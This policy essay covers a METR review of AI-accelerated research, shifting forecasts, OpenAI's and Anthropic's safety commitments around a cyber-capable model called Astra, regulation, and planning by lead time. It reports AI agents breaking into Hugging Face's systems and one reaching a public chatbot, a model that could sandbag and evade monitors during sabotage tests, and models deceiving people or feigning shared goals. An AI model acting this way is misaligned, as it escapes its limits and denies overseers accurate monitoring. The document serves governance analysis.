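Critics of the redactions have a serious point, because readers can't check the central conclusion or see how much AI contributed at each stage of training. Mowshowitz reports that METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe publicly, including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

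METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety research and making models more capable, but Anthropic cancelled that part of the investigation before METR reached a conclusion. Bot Mutiny adds that one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also disclosed that criticising redactions could affect its future access to AI companies, which gives it a reason to soften such criticism.

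McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, which would make the risk worse. The danger of speeding up other companies is a strong reason to hide a method that works, but a weaker reason to hide how METR weighed the evidence or how much its result depends on each type of data. However, METR found that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover.

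Brinsa's main concern is that if a model helps to build its successor, a delay in disclosing an internal advance can use up the time outsiders have to respond. In this case, the company discussed a possible doubling in a private report in August, and the public learned of it in November. At 1.9 times the old rate, a three-month delay covers as much progress as almost six months did before.

Redacted evidence can still be strong. METR regarded the hidden evidence as the most informative it had, and its conclusion agreed with the public benchmark estimate. METR is well informed, so its report should change a forecast. But because outsiders can't check the evidence, the report should change the forecast by less than the same result would if several teams had reproduced it.

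### How forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply. It had earlier judged that progress in 2025 was behind *AI 2027*, but in its update of 10 November, after METR's report, it judged that the AI-driven speed-up in research was ahead of that scenario. Both can be right, because the first comparison covered many kinds of progress in 2025 and the second covers one quantity in late 2026. AI could be less capable than in the scenario and still speed up research more, for example if assistants turned out to be more useful than expected.

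The update covers a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could take over AI research from people, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work. In another post, Mowshowitz quotes Eli Lifland, whose median date for the first system moved from about 2030 to 2027. The update now gives a unanimous forecast of 2027 for that system if nobody deliberately slows development, and a 35 to 65 percent chance that the second will arrive before 2028. It names METR's report as the single biggest influence on the change.

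Such a large move can follow from Bayes' rule if the speed-up was very unlikely under the earlier model. Suppose a forecaster had put 80 percent on a model in which the speed-up had a 4 percent chance, and 20 percent on a faster model in which it had a 40 percent chance. If the forecaster is certain the speed-up happened, the faster model's probability rises to 71 percent. But if there was a 15 percent chance that METR would report such a speed-up when none had happened, it rises only to 40 percent. Forecasters who agree on everything else can therefore reach very different probabilities if some trust METR's estimate more than others.

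Mowshowitz thinks the forecasts moved in the right direction but that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, though not far below. Unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also asks whether a forecast should be so sensitive to a few points on one graph. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace for months, so anyone who believed them had less reason to change their mind in November. The counterargument is that an outside check of the companies' statements is new evidence even if it agrees with them, because companies have an interest in how others see their progress.

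Todd reached similar dates with a different method, extrapolating Anthropic's data on automated research. In his extrapolation, which Mowshowitz quotes, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027, and that research is possibly close to fully automated by the end of the year. This depends on the automated share continuing to rise as it has so far, but the last tasks may be the hardest to automate, particularly choosing which research to pursue. Todd's extrapolation and METR's estimate also both use data from Anthropic, so they are only partly independent.

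### Will faster progress lead to still faster progress?

All these forecasts depend on what happens to the pace of progress after the crossing. Assuming a constant doubling time will underestimate progress if AI doubles the pace of research and the better AI then raises it further, and overestimate progress if research runs short of computing power, data or good ideas. The following example uses invented figures to show how long it would take to make progress that would have taken three years at the old rate.

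| Pace during each successive year's worth of progress | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 1×, 1×, 1× (old trend) | 36 months |
| 2×, 1.5×, 1.2× (growing bottlenecks) | 24 months |
| 2×, 2×, 2× (a lasting doubling) | 18 months |
| 2×, 3×, 4.5× (AI keeps adding speed) | 12.7 months |

A doubling measured today fits the last three rows equally well. METR saw no strong signs of diminishing returns and considers further acceleration a significant risk. However, it is not confident in its assessment, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

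So far, most of the acceleration has come from AI helping people rather than working alone. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI cannot yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that it might soon. In the example of the 10-day research cycle, AI that only writes code and analyses results can at most remove the 5.5 days of human work, which limits the speedup to 2.2-fold. AI that chose better experiments could exceed that limit by also reducing the number of cycles needed.

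## Do responses fixed in advance hold when a threshold comes early?

Faster progress leaves less time to decide what to do after each threshold is crossed. If-then commitments are meant to save that time by settling the response beforehand. In 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments came under pressure, and neither company applied the rule it had first published.

### The parts of a commitment

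An if-then commitment names a dangerous capability and needs a test for it, safeguards, a deadline for having them in place, and someone to check the developer's work. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer, which set out the idea, applies these parts to a model that could advise a novice on weapons of mass destruction. In that example, protecting the model from theft is essential because anyone with a copy can undo its training to refuse. The safeguards against misuse would count as good enough only if testers tried and failed to get dangerous advice from the model.

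In this example, a developer without the safeguards should not release such a model or even store it, which probably means pausing development at the first warning signs.

In 2024, Karnofsky wrote that boards and outside auditors could check the commitments at first, and that regulators might be able to write rules based on proven commitments after about two years. He also warned that if extremely dangerous abilities arrived within a few years, nobody should assume the commitments would be ready for them.

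OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has all five parts for its High thresholds but is missing one for its Critical thresholds, the next level up. The table compares the framework's Critical cyber threshold with Karnofsky's example.

| Part | Karnofsky's weapons example | OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Advising a novice well enough to make and release a weapon | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carrying out novel attacks when given only a general goal |
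| Test | Quick question tests, backed by trials with novices | Automated tests, backed by expert assessment |
| Safeguards | Users can't get the advice, and terrorists can't steal the model | Not yet specified |
| Deadline | Before release or even storage | Before further development |
| Who checks | The board and outside auditors, later regulators | An internal advisory group, company leaders and a board committee |

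OpenAI promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, objected that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

If the safeguards aren't ready when a threshold is crossed, the company can only respond with the pause it promised, and an earlier crossing makes that pause longer and the promise harder to keep. Suppose safeguards take 12 months to build and a company starts 14 months before it expects to need them. If the crossing comes on time, the company doesn't have to pause. If it comes 8 months early, the company has had only 6 months to build them and must pause for another 6, while it holds a model that its competitors may not have.

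### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Six months later, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. This crossing came before OpenAI had made the update it had promised, though nobody can call it early in the strict sense without a dated forecast.

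The announcement of 7 August also followed a July cyber test in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that didn't yet meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that safeguards had to stay ahead of the growing risks of developing and testing models inside the company. By 18 August, some Astra training met the new requirements, but many tasks were still waiting. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. The new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the model use it covered.

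On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones. During that test, Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it also built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file.

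OpenAI released the model two days later, but at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. It argued that defenders needed such tools to find flaws before attackers did, and that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. In tests designed to get around the models' restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none.

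These are large improvements, but a refusal rate of 91.5 percent is not enough by itself. If attempts were independent, someone who tried eight times would have about an even chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI therefore adds automatic filters and watches for suspicious accounts.

Monitoring also became less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When told to, Astra could underperform undetected and sometimes evade the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI says these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. They still matter because monitoring was one of the three safeguards OpenAI's response relied on.

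### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Whether OpenAI followed its framework depends on what counts as having "specified" safeguards. The framework required a halt to development until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which is much easier than building and testing them. On a generous reading, OpenAI specified its requirements in August and continued only the work that met them. On a stricter reading, all development of Astra should have stopped on 7 August, because the company was still defining its requirements over the following weeks. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, but the framework also requires extreme caution with models that are only forecast to reach it.

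OpenAI therefore did a lot, but it mostly followed rules it wrote after the model existed. The earlier commitment gave it a reason to act and to tell the public, but did not determine what it should do.

The time from suspicion to release was 27 days. Clymer and colleagues had estimated that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. OpenAI had a head start because it had been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February and its research systems since July. The August measures required risky work to be isolated from the internet, but they still left at least one serious gap. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that links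 this pause to a series of incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task.

OpenAI updated its written rules slowly. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but the company was still working on a framework for this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release. It had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

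### Promises that changed before the crossing

OpenAI had already loosened its commitment once. Its 2023 framework allowed it to release a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to continue developing a model only if that risk was "high" or lower. The 2025 version dropped the "medium" level and required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

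Anthropic's earlier policies promised to pause development and deployment if it lacked the necessary safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, replaced such commitments with Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports (Mehta, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, 2026). Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

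A reasonable argument for this change is that if a careful company stops, a careless one may reach the dangerous level first. Karnofsky's primer suggested an escape clause under which a company could drop its commitments if someone who didn't share them was close to building a more capable model. But Anthropic's new condition is much broader, because the company can avoid a pause whenever it lacks a significant lead, even if its competitors are careful too. Seven developers had a model at 150 or above on the Epoch Capabilities Index by April 2026, so significant leads may be rare.

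The timing also invites suspicion. That same month, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had scored just above the cutoff below which the company could have ruled out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. Outsiders can't tell from the timing alone whether Anthropic had learned that its old promise was unworkable or changed it because keeping it was about to become burdensome.

Anthropic still showed some caution after dropping the rule. InfoCom reports that Anthropic later delayed pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it says was independent of any safety incidents. But without a published rule, nobody outside the company can predict what would lead to another delay or how long it would last.

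### What the law requires

Some duties are no longer voluntary for companies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules in the EU, California and New York.

| Rule | What developers must do | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through its Code of Practice | Define risk tiers by capability, run further tests at set trigger points, and estimate when models might pass the highest tier | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches |
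| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework stating which precautions apply above dangerous capability thresholds | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and implement a framework for testing dangerous capabilities and reducing the risk | 72 hours |

The EU code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must show in another way that it meets the Act's binding requirements. The code's requirement that signatories estimate when they will cross a threshold is especially useful when one comes early, because regulators could compare each estimate with the actual date and see which companies were too slow to prepare.

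These laws tighten automatically only when a developer's model exceeds the compute threshold, which gives the developer new duties. After that, the developer largely decides which safeguards go with each level of capability. If it rewrites its framework, it also changes much of what the law requires it to do.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and EU rules. Its highest cyber tier has the same definition as the Critical threshold in the company's separate Preparedness Framework, which sets out OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI may continue to develop and release a model at that tier if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, with a suitable safety margin. OpenAI's promise to halt development is in the Preparedness Framework, so California's duty to follow a published framework probably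 doesn't cover the promise to halt.

The legal framework covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. It includes risks of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the latter starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But Mehta points out that systems a company builds only for its own use, which are often its most capable, remain largely outside formal regulation.

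### Triggers modelled on bank rules

Mehta proposes controls that tighten as models become riskier. The model is Basel III, a set of international banking standards that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Banks with riskier assets must hold more capital, and under Mehta's scheme, companies with riskier internal models would have to accept tighter controls and more testing. The first measure estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

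Compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach range from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level seen in the industry. Mehta's example is an internal research agent trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, with an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.15 × 10^25, below the illustrative top tier, which starts at 5 × 10^25. But the company has disclosed too little for a precise estimate, so the regulator uses the upper ends of its estimated ranges, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the result to 6.4 × 10^25, so the company's secrecy moves the model into the top tier, where treatment is stricter.

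The second measure counts hours of adversarial testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access. In the example, testers spend 1,680 hours on the model, but these count as 588 after weighting, and 1,000 are required. The third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, and the model gets 0.62 when it needs 0.75. The company must then isolate the agent from most networks, stop it from writing to the company's software pipeline, give no one else access to the agent, and allow an independent evaluation.

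The weights give a company a reason to allow outsiders more access. To make up the missing 412 weighted hours, a national institute would need 1,030 hours with the limited access in the example, but only 412 with full access. The company's own staff could also fill the gap in about 1,370 hours, which is roughly a week's work for 35 people. Mehta would discount hours that repeat earlier tests, which would make it harder to fill the gap this way.

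The first measure also misses any rise in autonomy that all leading models share, because its scale moves with them. The formula doesn't measure specific skills such as hacking either. Mehta therefore adds a separate trigger that tightens controls as soon as a model crosses a declared threshold on a dangerous-capability test. For a model like Astra, this trigger would probably matter more than the formula.

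Mehta also wants requirements to tighten when the whole industry speeds up. A public index would track the growth of compute at risk across the leading companies, benchmark trends, and crossings of danger thresholds. Even this scheme isn't fully automatic. The regulator would have to respond to the index publicly but could still decide how far to tighten the rules, an approach Mehta calls "guided discretion".

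Bank regulation also shows how companies might evade such rules. Banks chose favourable assumptions to make their assets look safer, so regulators required each bank's own figure to be at least 72.5 percent of the standard one. Mehta proposes standard scoring tables for AI for the same reason. He admits that the measures are rough estimates and that AI has no equivalent of a central bank to step in after a failure. He proposes starting with a voluntary pilot, since neither of the American agencies he has in mind can require the reports. The scheme is worth testing, but it isn't ready to replace direct tests of dangerous abilities.

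### Commitments nobody wrote down

A more radical proposal is for companies to honour the commitments they would have made years ago. Someone writing a rule in 2020 might have demanded a pause if an AI model deceived people or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done these things or something close to them. On this argument, companies should now pause until safety researchers at least agree on the necessary safeguards and the companies have put them in place.

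The argument is right that people easily get used to warning signs. Someone who would have found a behaviour alarming in 2020 should not dismiss it now just because it has become common. But nobody can know what a company would have promised, and critics can choose hypothetical promises that today's models would break. People in 2020 also knew less about which behaviours were dangerous. And researchers may never agree on the right safeguards, so the pause might never end.

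Companies' published promises are a firmer standard. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI would have had to argue under its 2023 framework that safeguards reduced the model's risk to "medium". It might have succeeded, but it would have had to use a scale it had chosen almost three years earlier.

### Rules or discretion?

A fixed rule can fail because a company weakens it before it takes effect, or because it forces a company to act when there is little danger. The first failure is much more common in the record. OpenAI replaced its original limit on releases, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind removed numbers from their thresholds. No company in these cases had to stop work on a harmless model for long because of a fixed rule.

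That comparison is somewhat biased against discretion, because when companies weaken a rule before it takes effect, nobody sees whether it would have been too strict. Some thresholds are badly chosen, and companies need some way to correct them. For example, a promise to halt development once a model matched the best virologists would have made OpenAI stop in April 2025, yet in the later laboratory trial similar models made little measurable difference to novices.

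Companies have also used their discretion to be cautious. OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's six-week delay went beyond what their published thresholds clearly required. But OpenAI's longest stops came after its agents had escaped their limits, and a safeguard against catastrophe has to work before the first serious failure. OpenAI also argues for common industry limits partly because pausing puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, which suggests that a company can't rely on its own restraint indefinitely.

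The best arrangement is probably a fixed rule that companies can depart from only in public. A company would specify the safeguards while all its models are well below the threshold. Before continuing work under an exception, it would have to publish the new evidence, name the person who approved the change, and set an end date for the exception. Anthropic could use the same procedure for its threshold on AI-accelerated research, where the baseline is open to dispute. A regulator or independent auditor should approve any exception lasting more than a few weeks, because the company would bear only part of the loss if its judgement were wrong.

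## Which policies should be brought forward, dropped or kept?

A policy that guards against a dangerous capability is most useful if it takes effect before the capability arrives. When forecasts move to earlier dates, as several did in November 2026, planners should compare the new dates with each policy's lead time, the time from the decision until the policy takes effect. Lead time includes finding money, passing any necessary laws, hiring staff and getting companies to comply, so it is usually much longer than the technical work alone.

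### How much value does a slow policy lose?

Suppose planners saw a 60 percent chance that a dangerous capability was more than 36 months away, and an early crossing lowers their estimate to 25 percent. (These figures are invented.) If a policy has the same value whenever it is ready in time and no value if it is late, its expected value falls in proportion to its chance of being ready in time.

| Lead time | Chance of being in time, before the crossing | Chance of being in time, after the crossing | Expected value kept | Benefit needed per unit of cost, before | Benefit needed per unit of cost, after |
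|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 97% | 90% | 93% | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| 18 months | 85% | 50% | 59% | 1.18 | 2 |
| 36 months | 60% | 25% | 42% | 1.67 | 4 |

Long projects lose most, but not all, of their expected value when a threshold is crossed early. A 36-month project now has a 25 percent chance of being ready in time, down from 60 percent before the crossing. It is still worth starting if success would bring five times its cost, because the expected benefit is 1.25 times the cost. A project that would bring three times its cost is no longer worth starting, because its expected benefit has fallen from 1.8 times the cost to 0.75 times.

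Paying to speed up a policy becomes much more worthwhile when a threshold is crossed early. Suppose a policy with an 18-month lead time would bring a benefit of 20 if ready in time, and a government could cut the lead time to 6 months for an extra cost of 5. Before the crossing, this would have raised the chance of being ready in time from 85 to 97 percent, a gain worth 2.4, which is less than the extra cost. After the crossing, it raises the chance from 50 to 90 percent, a gain worth 8, which is more than the extra cost.

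After an early crossing, planners should judge a project by the time it still needs rather than its total length. A 36-month project that began 18 months ago has a 50 percent chance of finishing in time, and the funder has already paid for part of it. Cancelling every three-year project would end some that are nearly finished.

Many policies do some good even when they are late. A stockpile of respirators, for example, still protects people if it is ready a year after AI first makes biological attacks easier. If a late policy keeps 30 percent of its value, the 36-month project in the table retains 66 percent of its earlier expected value instead of 42 percent.

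### Planning around assumptions

Military planners faced a similar problem when the Cold War ended and plans based on existing trends stopped making sense. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that the research institute RAND developed for the US Army. Planners take an existing plan, identify the assumptions it depends on, and ask which could fail within the period the plan covers. A later RAND book on the method, also called *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had forgotten they were making.

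The table applies the method's main terms to an invented plan for protecting computer networks from AI-assisted attacks.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Important assumption | A belief about the future whose failure would significantly change the plan | Attackers won't have a model as capable as today's best for at least 18 months |
| Signpost | An event or threshold that clearly shows the assumption becoming more or less likely to fail | An open-weight model comes within a few points of today's best on a cyber test |
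| Shaping action | An attempt to prevent the assumption from failing, or to make it fail if that would help | Companies protect their best models from theft |
| Hedging action | Preparation for the assumption's failure | Network operators start repairing their most exposed software now |

Dewar and colleagues warn that a signpost must be unambiguous and must not result from a deliberate attempt to mislead. This standard is hard to meet for AI, because a government that used METR's redacted findings at Anthropic as a signpost could not check them without its own access.

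*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) builds on this method for decisions that planners must revise over decades, such as how to protect the Rhine Delta in the Netherlands as the climate changes. Planners work out when each measure will stop meeting its goals, its "tipping point". The expected date of that point is the measure's "sell-by date". They then map which measures could follow, monitor signposts, and choose a trigger value for each signpost. Some measures start immediately, while others wait until a signpost reaches its trigger.

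A quick measure may not be enough. In one of their illustrations, current policy begins to miss its targets after 4 years. One replacement would last only about 5 more years, while two others would work for the whole century. A voluntary agreement among AI companies to share information might be a similar stopgap. It could start soon but would probably need replacing once a company had a strong reason to hide a result.

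In the Dutch case, planners need only a rough date for a tipping point, such as 50 years from now, give or take 10. They can see the trigger and still have years to respond. AI could go from a trigger to a dangerous capability in less time than it takes to pass a law, so governments should do the slow work beforehand and hold back only what they can start quickly. For example, they could draft a testing rule and recruit the testers now, then bring the rule into force when a signpost reaches its trigger.

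Neither group claims to have proved that its method leads to better outcomes. Dewar and colleagues write that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. Haasnoot and colleagues tested theirs on paper, by applying it to a real Dutch planning problem. Both methods are good for finding a plan's weak points, but they don't supply the probabilities.

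### Sorting measures by lead time

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, makes 23 recommendations on how to prepare for automated AI research. It chose measures that target serious and irreversible harms, barely slow the spread of existing AI, and cost little or bring benefits even if the danger never comes. It rejected measures that would put cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that others could easily misuse.

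*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) similarly proposes that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while spending almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. It argues that recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible legal powers take years, so a government that waits for clear evidence of danger will start too late.

The table sorts the main measures. Apart from the figure for power lines, the lead times are rough estimates.

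| Measure | Lead time | What could start at once | After an early crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Weeks if voluntary, often more than a year by law | Confidential reports to the government | Bring forward |
| Evaluator staff and budgets | 1 to 3 years | Borrowed experts and contracts with outside testers | Bring forward in stages |
| Security of model weights | Months for basic steps, years for protection against states | A small secure data centre | Bring forward |
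| Emergency powers | Days under existing law, often more than a year for new law | Drafting narrow powers with an end date | Prepare but hold back |
| Verification technology | 2 years or more | Prizes and shared test equipment | Keep, with more money |
| Treaties | Several years | Talks on common guidelines | Keep the talks |
| New power lines | About 10 years | Easier permits | No reason to change |

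**Reporting duties.** Companies already have information that would be useful for nearly every later decision. IFP wants them to publish, among other things, how AI use in their research is changing, how often people review AI's work, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. It would leave these disclosures voluntary and use the law mainly for risk management, incidents and whistleblower protection. Leaving them voluntary is a weakness, because a company is most likely to withhold these figures when they are alarming.

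Confidential reports would be a better legal requirement for sensitive figures. Winter and Bullock point out that such reports give a government detailed information without making trade secrets public. An American rule proposed in 2024 would have required about five companies to each send the government roughly one email every few months. The government never finalised the rule, which shows that even a light duty can fail for political reasons. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports on the risks of models used inside a company. But Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023, so even a simple bill may not pass quickly.

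**Evaluator staff and budgets.** IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the American government, at least $84 million a year. An earlier IFP proposal called for the same budget and 184 staff. According to Winter and Bullock, the UK gives its equivalent institute roughly ten times what CAISI receives. More money alone won't staff CAISI quickly, because AI companies can pay many times a government salary.

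A government can get some of the benefits of a new laboratory before the laboratory is complete. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve of private-sector experts whom officials could call on in an emergency. IFP proposes placing CAISI staff inside the leading companies, which would let officials see internal models. Companies might object to giving this access, but they could start by admitting a few staff, with agreed limits on what information those staff may take away.

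Work on **securing model weights** should start early because a government can't undo a theft, and most later safeguards depend on knowing who has the model. Anyone who steals a model's weights (its parameters) can run it without the developer's controls. IFP says that well-resourced states can currently steal them. It cites RAND estimates of $37–50 million for a small secure data centre and $277–345 million for a larger one, both built with existing hardware.

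**Emergency powers.** Existing emergency powers can take effect within days, which makes them more valuable when a threshold is crossed early and other measures would come too late. Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals because a government could use them against its critics. They cite a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. An early crossing doesn't reduce the risk of abuse, so a narrow power that requires published evidence and ends after a few months would be safer than a broad one passed in a hurry.

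**Verification technology.** Countries or companies that agree to limit some AI work need a way to check one another. IFP lists several possible methods, such as measuring a data centre's power use to tell whether it is training a model or only running one, or repeating a small sample of its computations. None of these methods is mature, and IFP says that barely 50 people work in the field by some optimistic measures. Nobody yet knows whether an operator could disguise training by changing the data centre's pattern of power use.

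More money could speed up this work because testers lack equipment. One advanced AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions. IFP proposes contests in which teams try to break a mock agreement without getting caught. Prototypes might still come too late, so IFP also wants intelligence agencies to find foreign data centres through satellite images and records of chip sales. A government would then learn where the chips are, but much less about what they are used for.

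**Treaties.** Winter and Bullock see no realistic chance that the US or Europe will soon accept an international treaty banning frontier AI development. IFP suggests using the US dialogue with China to work on common guidelines and discuss how to verify them. These talks take few resources, and a later agreement would need much of the same groundwork.

**Resilience.** IFP also wants defenders to repair software and prepare for biological attacks. Based on a historical lag of about eight months, it expects Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. Epoch estimates a lag of about four months for open-weight models, which would have left defenders even less time. Operation Patchlight, a proposed three-year effort to use AI to find and fix software flaws, would not finish by the end of 2026, but each program would be safer as soon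 as it was repaired. Biological defences need more physical work than software repairs do, such as building factories and collecting samples, so faster AI research will shorten their lead times less.

**Power lines.** IFP supports faster permits for electricity projects as a way to extend America's lead in AI. New transmission lines take about ten years on average to plan, permit and build, so they can't help with a capability expected in two or three years. An early crossing is therefore not a reason to build them, though lawmakers may have other good reasons.

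Winter and Bullock argue that a measure can be worth funding even if there is a 95 percent chance that the money will be wasted, because so much depends on how the arrival of powerful AI goes. This argument is more convincing for money than for scarce specialists and political attention. For example, if the same few engineers could either secure model weights this year or design verification devices that might be ready in three years, a government has to choose which they work on.

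### Useful on any timeline, or only if time is short

In *Import AI 405*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) separates policies by how much people would regret them if powerful AI took longer than expected to arrive. His "no regret" actions are useful whether it arrives in 2030 or 2040. They include supporting independent testing, monitoring AI's effects on the economy, investing in chip factories and electricity, and improving security at the leading AI companies.

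Clark thought these steps would almost certainly not be enough if powerful systems arrived in late 2026 or 2027. Governments and companies might then need what he calls "regretful actions", such as security so strict that it makes daily work miserable, compulsory testing by outsiders before release, or public demonstrations of how people could misuse AI. Each could cause a backlash if the danger did not come soon. He left open which of these actions to take. His company would have to bear the cost of compulsory testing, so it has an interest in what he recommends.

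Whether a policy makes sense on most timelines depends on how far it goes. Better security is useful on almost any timeline, but extreme security might slow research for years and lead companies to abandon those measures later. IFP's requirement that a measure should cost little or bring benefits even without the danger is close to Clark's "no regret" test. Policies chosen this way are easier to pass, but they exclude measures that are worthwhile only when the danger is near.

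The invented forecast from earlier shows when such a measure becomes worthwhile. Suppose compulsory testing takes 6 months to set up and lasts until month 18. It brings a net benefit of 30 if the dangerous capability arrives during that year, and costs 10 if it arrives earlier or later. Let p be the chance that it arrives during the year:

Act when 30 × p > 10 × (1 − p), or p > 25 percent

Before the early crossing, p was 97 − 85, or 12 percent, so the testing rule was not worth adopting. Now p is 90 − 50, or 40 percent, so the rule is worth adopting. If lawmakers could reduce the cost of a false alarm from 10 to 3, for instance by covering fewer companies, the cutoff would fall to about 9 percent, and the rule would have been worth adopting even before the crossing.

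### Where does effort count most?

Researchers and funders have another decision to make, which is how to divide their effort between futures in which powerful AI comes soon and futures in which it comes later. They may be tempted to concentrate on whichever date is most likely. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research organisation, argues that they should also ask how much good their work would do in each case:

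Priority = probability of the scenario × leverage in that scenario

Leverage is the expected effect of a given effort if the scenario comes true. Forethought compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For people trying to prevent AI from taking control from humans, it divides leverage into two factors:

Leverage = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover

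The usual argument for concentrating on short timelines is that the risk is higher and fewer people are working on it. Forethought accepts both points but says that how well the future goes without an AI takeover matters too. Preventing a takeover does less good if the world then suffers a devastating war, or if a few people seize almost all power. Two contributors to Forethought's note, Mia and Will, estimated the chance of avoiding such outcomes if AI automates its own research by 2027 and if it does so by 2035. They concluded that a future without a takeover is worth about 30 to 50 percent more in the 2035 scenario.

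At the top of that range, a researcher who could reduce takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to reduce it by more than 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to have more leverage there. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers could do so because they can start immediately. It is less convinced that funders could, since new organisations need time to hire and train people, and funders might later be able to pay for large numbers of AI workers.

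Funders may also have more money later. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds much AI safety work, has grown 10 to 25 percent a year. At that rate, its resources would grow roughly twofold to sixfold from 2027 to 2035. But the growth could stop, and money that arrives after the important decisions are made does little good.

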